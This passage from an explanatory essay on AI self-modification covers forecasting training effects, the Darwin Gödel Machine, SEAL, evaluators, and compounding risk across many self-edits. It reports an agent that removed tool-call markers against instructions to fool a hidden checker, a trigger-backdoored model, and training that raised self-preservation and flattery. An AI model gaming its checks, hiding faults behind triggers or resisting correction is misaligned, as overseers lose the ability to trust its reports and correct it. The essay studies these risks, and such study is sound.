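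The leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting the effects on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been bad at forecasting in general rather than at forecasting effects on themselves in particular.

The best method scored 0.801. An AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly it pushed towards the fault and towards bad behaviour overall. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with the fault's usual frequency and the model's own rate before training. The formula gave nearly all the weight to the dataset's overall push towards bad behaviour, and the information about the particular model added little. If this holds more widely, an agent may learn more about a proposed change by studying the training data than by studying itself.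 However, the benchmark used finished models, which may differ from one another less than the saved copies whose responses went in opposite directions. It also measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match how it behaves in conversation.

Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and self-preservation. They trained three models to show more of each trait and measured what happened to the other 23. Several methods then tried to predict these changes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked them perfectly, and 0 that it was no help:

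| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training in other models | 0.71 |
| The model's average change under training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

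The models' predictions about themselves were somewhat informative, but they were the least accurate in the table. Claude is far more capable than the models it was predicting, so its greater accuracy does not rule out that they had some private information about themselves. A predictor of similar ability would make a fairer comparison.

The top row suggests that the woman considering the memory operation may learn more about its result from the surgeon's other patients than from introspection, provided that their brains resemble hers about as closely as these models resemble one another. The third row suggests that acting out a change can also be informative, although she cannot make herself trust her memories less just by deciding to.

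Some of the changes would worry anyone who ordered the training. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. Even training on neutral data shifted some traits. One Qwen model became less caring towards users and refused fewer harmful requests, apparently because fine-tuning undid some of its earlier training. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so individual results may partly reflect chance. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites similar cases, including one in which training models to be warmer caused them to flatter users and make substantially more errors.

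Forecasts that use the network's internal activations do better in some respects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted unintended behaviour without training the model. In one test, it predicted that a behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted an increase, which simpler checks of the data missed completely, but anyone who approved the training based on this forecast would have got nearly three times as much of the behaviour as they expected.

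### A system that rewrites its own tools

If nobody can predict an edit well, one can make it on a copy and test the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one programming agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeated this loop 80 times:

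1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents get a larger test.
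5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step allows a change that looks bad at first to lead to a better one later. On one benchmark, performance dropped twice in the lineage that led to the best agent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions that could not improve the agent making the edits, or that kept only the latest agent, did worse. The successful changes were ordinary improvements to the agent's working methods. For example, one change let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and another had it make several attempts and use a language model to choose the best.

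The 50% score is hard to interpret as a measure of programming ability because SWE-bench is one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues note that language models have probably seen it in training. This matters less for the claim that the agent improved, because the first and last agents used the same language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had not evolved on Polyglot.

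The language model stayed frozen throughout the run. The system changed which tools the model had, what it saw and how often it tried again, but not how the model turned a given text into an answer. This is closer to the woman buying a better notebook than to her having the operation. Zhang and colleagues also did not let the system change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

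Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure defined over all of an agent's descendants. Hyperagents, also from 2026, probably goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable as well, and its gains extend across domains.

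### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system that changes a language model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which in this task is a list of statements that follow from the passage. Ordinary training on these statements updates the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers test several self-edits for each passage in this way and train the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

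The model's accuracy was 32.7% before any training on the passages, and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on its own first attempts at self-edits raised accuracy to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better self-edits, the model reached 47.0%, slightly higher than when it trained on statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

Of the systems in this section, SEAL comes closest to an opaque agent modifying itself. The model chooses what to train on, and the training alters the process that produces its answers. It has no description of itself to work from, because Zweiger and colleagues considered it infeasible to show the model its own weights. Instead, it learns which kinds of text tend to improve it, much as a student might find that writing summaries helps her remember lectures even if she doesn't know how her memory works.

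But the test covered only the new passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They had not rewarded the model for keeping what it knew, and they suggest penalising such losses.

The model also could not change the method used to update its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that updates the system, but both studies let the model choose only the training data and some settings.

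### What a test can establish

One can test an edited system without understanding it. Suppose a system answers 300 questions after an edit and makes no serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1%, the probability of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The rate is therefore probably below 1%. The calculation works equally well for a calculator, a brain or a neural network, but only if the questions are a random sample of those the system will face.

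Emergent misalignment shows how badly this condition can fail. Someone who trains a model to program and then tests only its programming will not see what it says about money or power. A broader test may also miss the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and that model showed broader misalignment only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't include the trigger would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many questions they asked.

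Some understanding of the system helps people decide where to look. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's sampled answers showed misalignment. They first had to discover the feature in misaligned models, so it is a useful warning of a known problem but may miss problems nobody has found yet. They also found that training on about 200 good examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. An edit with unforeseen effects is less dangerous when someone outside the system can notice and reverse them.

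### When the edit changes the evaluator

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the standard of success stays the same. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 answers right and marks all 100 correctly. An edit then makes its marking more lenient without changing the answers, so it passes 85 and reports a 15-point improvement. Someone would have to mark both sets of answers by the same standard to discover that nothing has improved. As with the process that always passed itself, more questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

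*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) gives a general treatment of this problem. It represents three things a system does as mathematical operators. U updates the system, D applies the tests the system uses to tell its own features apart, and R produces the system's description of itself. If [U, R], defined as UR − RU, is zero, describing the system and then updating the description gives the same result as updating the system and then describing it.

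Suppose that the self-description applies the tests twice, so that R = D². Writing out the products gives:

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

If the update does not interfere with the tests, [U, D] is zero and so is the whole expression. Otherwise, the expression is zero only if its terms happen to vanish or cancel. Perrier proves the same for any self-description that combines the tests with things the update does not affect. An agent that changes its own tests will therefore usually find that its new self-description does not match its old one.

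This result is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem shows only that the descriptions will usually disagree, not which one is right. Replacing a thermometer that reads two degrees too high also changes the reading in an unchanged room, and the new reading is better. The theorem also assumes that updates and self-descriptions can be represented as linear operators, which is a strong simplification for a language model. Perrier also calls such systems the liar paradox on a larger scale. That comparison is less convincing, because Perrier's version of the paradox arises when an expression of this kind is zero, while the theorem about self-modification concerns a nonzero one.

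An agent can judge whether an edit to itself is an improvement only if it has a standard that the edit does not change. Similarly, checking whether a new thermometer is better requires another thermometer or a bowl of melting ice. Perrier mentions an earlier observation that anyone who builds a real Gödel machine must either add evaluators endlessly, each to check the last, or declare one of them fixed.

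It is not always obvious what a system has kept fixed. Perrier counts the Darwin Gödel Machine among the systems with a fixed benchmark, but also lists it as an example of a system that can alter its own tests. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agents could add an internal step for judging their own solutions but could not change the benchmark that scored them.

Even a fixed evaluator can fail if an edit changes the evidence it relies on. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on a second problem, in which the language model sometimes fabricated tool calls and their output. The agent's code put special markers around the record of each real tool call. The model could copy these markers into a fabricated record, and a hidden checker looked for the copies. One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, despite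 instructions to leave them alone. The checker then found nothing, although the model could still fabricate results. Selecting the agent with the highest score would have favored this one over another that scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem.

The agents could not see the checking code, and Zhang and colleagues report that this sort of gaming was more frequent when agents could see it. They discovered this case by reading the change. They suggest that future systems include a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. This case suggests that the system should also be unable to modify the records that part depends on.

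SEAL could lose this separation. Its questions came with the passages, which limits it to texts for which someone has already written questions. To remove this limit, Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. The passage would still constrain the answers, but the choice of questions would depend on the same weights that each self-edit changes. If the model overlooked a kind of fact when writing its self-edit, it might leave that kind of fact out of the test as well.

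The woman can keep some of the evidence where the operation cannot alter it. She could choose a set of dated photographs and letters, and her sister could question her about the events in them once before the operation and once after, then mark both sets of answers. This would not tell her how the circuit works, and it would cover only events that left a record. If a record is wrong, her sister will mark a correct memory as a mistake, and the woman will have agreed in advance not to overrule the result.

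## How the risk adds up over many changes

The woman's sister can test her before and after one operation. But over a thousand operations, each on the brain left by the last, a small chance of harm each time could add up to near certainty. An agent that does not know exactly how it reasons might therefore be able to change itself safely once, but not many times in a row.

Benja Fallenstein, who later wrote with Soares about self-reference, put this argument to Jacob Steinhardt in an online discussion in 2013. Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered in practice, because people predict their own behaviour without running into it. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become far more intelligent while keeping its values. It considers billions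 of mostly small changes to itself and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might end up with very different values or stop working. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change required, find that it could not reach that confidence by ordinary reasoning, and stop making changes long before the billionth. The only way he knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes was formally verified proof, in which a computer checks every step. He said a convincing case that an emulation could get through many changes by ordinary reasoning would move him towards Steinhardt's view.

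### The arithmetic of a long series

Let p be the chance that one change leads to disaster, and N the number of changes. If the changes fail independently, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout is:

(1 − p)ᴺ

If each of N changes independently has a probability p of failing, then p can be at most about 0.01/N for a 99% chance that none of them fails. For a billion changes, that limit is about 1 in 100 billion per change.

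The agent could try to establish such a low rate by installing a change in a fresh copy of itself, watching for disaster, and repeating the trial many times. Just as 300 clean answers showed that a failure rate was probably below 1%, n clean trials give 95% confidence that it is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is about 5% when p is 3/n. Together, the two formulas require about 300 × N clean trials for each change:

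| Changes in the series | Highest acceptable failure rate per change | Clean trials needed per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

At a million trials a second, testing the whole series in the last row would take about ten million years.

These figures apply to an agent that has to establish separately that each change is safe. An agent that could rehearse the entire series on isolated copies would need far fewer trials. If the whole series has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every change passes 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however many changes there are. So 300 clean trials of each change would limit the risk of the whole series to about 1%. But the agent would have to know the whole series in advance, and the bound holds only if no trial fails. An agent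 that discards each failed change and proposes another will eventually accept some bad ones that passed by luck. A slow shift in the emulation's values might also not appear in any trial short enough to repeat.

Careful thought without testing has its own weakness, because an agent can overlook the same kind of problem again and again. Suppose it judges each of 20 changes to be 99.9% safe, and so expects a 98% chance of surviving them all. If it has missed something about three of them, which are really only 80% safe, its true chance is:

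0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 50%

### The human record

A participant in the discussion of the tiling paper objected that people constantly make small changes to themselves without serious trouble. The participant said that people's goals shift somewhat, but that determined people can keep them close to where they started. Yudkowsky answered that nobody makes billions of changes in sequence, so human experience does not show that human reasoning is good enough to handle that many.

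A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a woman changes one mental habit every week for fifty years, and none of the 2,600 changes is a disaster. By the 3/n rule, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 900. That is reassuring about next week's change, but far too weak to show that even a thousand changes would be safe. Most changes of habit are also easier to reverse than an edit to her brain would be.

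Another participant thought fairly reliable self-prediction was enough only if a single failure could not ruin all later predictions. Steinhardt replied that people keep predicting well after being wrong, and that an agent thrown into disarray by one bad prediction would not function for long anyway.

The other participant answered that people can cope in this way because their mistakes about themselves usually have limited effects. Someone who wrongly predicts how she will behave at a party is wrong about one evening, and her predictions can still be right on average. But if she wrongly predicts the effect of changing how she makes decisions, the mistake affects every later decision, including those about further changes.

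Steinhardt's reply is a good reason to expect working agents to tolerate ordinary mistakes. It is less clear that they would tolerate mistaken edits to themselves, since an agent can survive for years without making one.

### Why Yudkowsky preferred proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained that he did not want proofs for the sake of absolute certainty. He wanted to avoid a risk that recurs independently with each change. Suppose there is a probability a that the agent's whole method of checking is unsound, which would lead to disaster at some point. If the method is sound, each change still has an independent probability q of going wrong. The total risk is then:

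a + (1 − a) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

If a is 1% and q is zero, the total risk is 1% whether the agent makes one change or a billion. If q is instead one in a million, a thousand changes add only about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, but a billion changes make disaster practically certain.

Proofs can bring q close to zero, because a valid proof from true axioms always has a true conclusion. The remaining risk is mostly that the axioms are false, and all the proofs share it. Yudkowsky therefore thought that testing average performance on a set of problems was unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals. He recommended something like proof only for certain changes at certain stages of development.

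A proof checker also has to run correctly on real hardware, and the theorem has to capture what the agent cares about. The second requirement is a serious problem for the emulation. It could perhaps prove that a faster simulator would make every simulated neuron fire exactly as before, since that proof need not mention beliefs or values. But the emulation wants to become more intelligent, so many of its changes have to alter how its neurons fire. To prove that such a change preserves its values, it would need a formal statement of which patterns of firing amount to valuing something, and nobody has one. Fallenstein's argument therefore gives the emulation a good reason to stop early, but the emulation can make little use of proof to go further.

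### Choosing changes that are easy to check

Steinhardt compared the problem to program analysis. No general method can decide every interesting question about every program, but researchers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs. He argued that an agent similarly does not have to analyse every possible change, because it chooses which changes to consider.

He gave the example of an agent whose program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates its utility. To replace the part of the program that chooses actions, the agent has to show that from some point on, the new version will always have higher utility than the old one would have had. This is hard to show for an arbitrary replacement. But the agent can divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and allow a move from one group to another whenever some state in the first could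 lead to some state in the second. A computer can then check every possible path between the groups.

The valve controller could use this method to check a simpler condition, that the tank never overflows. It might divide the water levels into low, normal, high and overflowing. If a proposed program closes the inlet whenever the level is high, the level can move between low and normal, and from normal to high, but from high it can only stay the same or fall. As long as the tank does not start out overflowing, no path leads to an overflow, so the new program is safe. The map may include moves that never happen in practice, so the controller will sometimes reject a safe program, but it will not approve a dangerous one if the map includes every move that can happen.

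Someone who worked on program analysis objected that unanswerable questions do come up in practice, and that researchers deal with them largely by designing languages and methods in which they cannot arise. The objection partly supports Steinhardt, since an agent could restrict itself in the same way.

Fallenstein replied that he was not worried about unanswerable questions of this kind. Steinhardt had also suggested requiring a proof of safety with every proposed change, and Fallenstein said that MIRI's work started from this strategy. The strategy becomes difficult over a long series of changes. If each AI builds the next, the millionth is designed by a system far more intelligent than the first, and neither the human designers nor the first AI can analyse it in detail. They have to rely on the general argument that each system builds only safe successors because its predecessor built it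 to do so. An AI that tries to prove this about successors that use its own proof system runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein thought Steinhardt was relying on such an argument himself. Steinhardt considered the first AI safe because it would accept only changes with proofs of safety, but he did not think the AI needed to be able to reason this way about its successors. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would use that reasoning, and he doubted MIRI's arguments when he tried to apply them to concrete systems. Fallenstein could offer only simplified logical agents as examples, because nobody knew how to write down a real AI of the kind he had in mind.

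For a short series of changes, Steinhardt's approach seems sufficient wherever an agent has a description of the part it wants to change. An opaque agent can use the approach on its tools and other parts it understands well, but not on the process that forms its beliefs, because it lacks the description it would need.

### Failures that share a cause or that someone notices

The total risk is much lower if the changes tend to fail together. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano observes that one can divide almost any large change into many small ones without making it overwhelmingly likely to fail, because failures of related changes tend to coincide. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 similar changes, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance that all of them succeed is about 0.004% if they fail independently, but 99% if they either all fail or all succeed.

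Yudkowsky's case for proof has the same structure, with the axioms as the shared cause of failure. A good checking method that falls short of proof could also keep the risk from building up over many changes, if its mistakes are systematic enough. But the agent would still need evidence that hardly any other failures occur, because even very rare ones matter over a billion changes.

An agent can also survive a failure by noticing and reversing it. Suppose one change in a thousand goes wrong, and the agent or someone watching catches all but one in a thousand of these failures in time. Then only one change in a million causes lasting harm. Over a thousand changes, the risk of lasting harm is about 0.1%, but a billion changes would still produce about a thousand uncaught failures.

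In a later online debate, one researcher argued that mistakes in self-modification would usually make a system less competent rather than dangerous, and that it would still be competent enough to undo them. He cited OpenAI's game-playing bots, which played well despite a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25. His opponent cited Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules. It sometimes damaged itself so badly that it stopped working, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. Unlike the bots' bug, which affected what they learned, Eurisko's changes affected the program that would have had to make the repair.

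Christiano is most concerned about errors that leave a program behaving almost as intended but subtly change its goals, giving it a motive to hide the error. He thinks these errors are probably much easier to avoid than all bugs. Earlier versions of the system can watch the new one at work, and an unanticipated situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. The language model that misbehaved only after a trigger is a reason for some caution about relying on observation alone. That case shows that a fault can stay hidden, but researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the case is little evidence of how often one would arise by accident.

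### Success without a theory

In the 2013 discussion, Christiano agreed that some supporters had overstated the importance of his result on agents that assign probabilities to their own probabilities, but he thought Steinhardt had dismissed the underlying problem too quickly. People seem able to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs correspond to reality. No one had found a formal framework that captures this reasoning, though human success suggests that one may exist.

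Steinhardt argued that human reasoning seems so far from the difficulties Gödel and Löb discovered that those difficulties are a strange place to start. He denied that he considered a problem unimportant just because people can solve it. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into those difficulties, but doubted that it could make an agent confident enough to change itself many times.

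Steinhardt and Fallenstein eventually found where they disagreed. Steinhardt accepted, with some qualifications, that even if human reasoning is not safe enough for repeated self-modification, its existence suggests that something similar might be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find such a form of reasoning, since AI researchers would be unlikely to find a safe one by accident unless most forms were easy to make safe.

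### Whether an agent would notice its own ignorance

An agent that understood how the risk adds up could refuse risky changes. In the debate about Eurisko, the researcher who expected most mistakes to be reversible also expected self-modification to come from a generally capable AI that understood how its parts fit together. He thought such an AI would realise that changing a part of itself might damage its ability to fix mistakes, so it would be very careful and try the change on an isolated copy first. He thought he could improve a human being in this way if he had a tool he understood and the chance to experiment.

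His opponent replied that it would depend on the tool. He would probably use a dial that raised his intelligence, though he would worry about side effects such as brain cancer. He would probably not trust himself with a tool for rearranging his cells, because he could not foresee the results. The first researcher answered that he would then decline to use it, or study it for a long time first.

The opponent mainly worried that an agent might become able to change itself before it understood how much it needed to know. For example, it might expect an edit to affect its actions but not its values, and assume that its later self would be disappointed by any bad results and undo the edit. It might not realise that the edit would also remove the disappointment. An agent could also be reckless without making an obviously bad decision. If it accepts every change that it correctly judges to be 99.99%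 safe, its chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 independent changes is only about 37%.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a reason to expect AIs to be more cautious. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons that it threatens humans, even when the creator produces it by modifying its own code. What an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a successor with different goals, and giving a successor the right goals. An AI that can recognise the danger but cannot yet prevent it has good reason not to improve itself. Salib considers the safer orders much more likely. He predicts that, if the decision is left to AIs, progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability.

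But recognising a danger does not always lead to restraint. Salib suggests that competition may explain why people keep improving AI despite the risks, though he expects AIs to cooperate better than people do. It is also easier to recognise that more capable successors can be dangerous than to recognise that a particular small edit will produce a dangerous one. In the experiments on choosing homes and films, how well people thought they understood their own choices did not predict how well they actually understood them. An opaque agent could therefore accept Salib's argument and still misjudge which changes it applies to.

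### Leaving the work to later systems

Christiano argues that researchers probably do not need to solve this problem before they build human-level AI. He assumes an AI that shares our values and estimates every quantity at least as well as we do. The value of creating a particular successor is one such quantity, so the AI will weigh the successor's benefits against its risks about as well as we would. Like people, it can trust its judgment because of its past record, without an axiom that its beliefs are true. If a change requires very high confidence, the AI can also work out how to reach that confidence.

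He also thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Once AI systems do most of the design work, ten improvements of 30% each make them more than 13 times as productive, and the earlier methods soon become obsolete, so the relevant number of changes is in the tens. An agent can collect small improvements and install them together, since waiting for a 30% gain reduces its speed by less than a quarter. One commenter thought 30% was large for a single improvement in machine learning, but even at 3% each, about 90 improvements would give the same total gain. By the earlier formula, a series of 90 changes needs about 27,000 clean trials per change, which is demanding but far fewer than 300 billion.

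One reason to do the work in advance is that an AI might become good enough at programming and mathematics to improve itself before it was good at judging whether the modified version would keep its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called this a competence gap. Christiano accepted that abilities might develop unevenly, but he would be surprised by an AI that understood why it was so capable and could not work out why it had the right motives, especially if people were available to explain.

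The first AI might also reject some valid form of reasoning and build successors that reject it too, making the mistake permanent. Christiano doubts this, because a system trying to predict the world well will tend to adopt whatever reasoning leads to correct predictions. Such correction seems more likely for errors that produce wrong predictions than for errors about what is worth wanting, which no prediction would expose.

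Fallenstein moved considerably towards Christiano's position. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, he takes seriously a plan to start with an AI as good as people at mathematical philosophy and let it make tens of significant improvements. The resulting system, perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable, would then devise a decision-making method reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. He had at first thought the initial AI would probably be too difficult to create.

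The plan still needs an AI that can judge its first few changes well. Christiano assumes that an AI can estimate the effects of training as well as people can. This is a substantial assumption, because language models did poorly when researchers asked them to forecast how training would affect them. People may not be very good at these forecasts either, since training has often surprised them.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more recent form of the idea, in which each generation of AI makes the next one better aligned, wiser and more competent. If the systems want people to be able to correct them, they will help strengthen that desire, and the arrangement may be stable. Their wisdom also has to improve, probably faster than it would if developers focused only on making the systems more capable.

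A simple model shows why this would change the arithmetic. Let dₙ measure how far the nth system has drifted from the original values. Each generation adds an error e, but first removes a tenth of the drift it inherits:

dₙ₊₁ = 0.9dₙ + e

The drift then levels off at 10e, however many generations follow. Without the correction, a thousand errors of size e in the same direction would add up to 1,000e. But each generation can remove only the drift it recognises, and it judges by standards inherited from the previous system. If those standards have drifted too, it may correct nothing, or correct its successor in the wrong direction.
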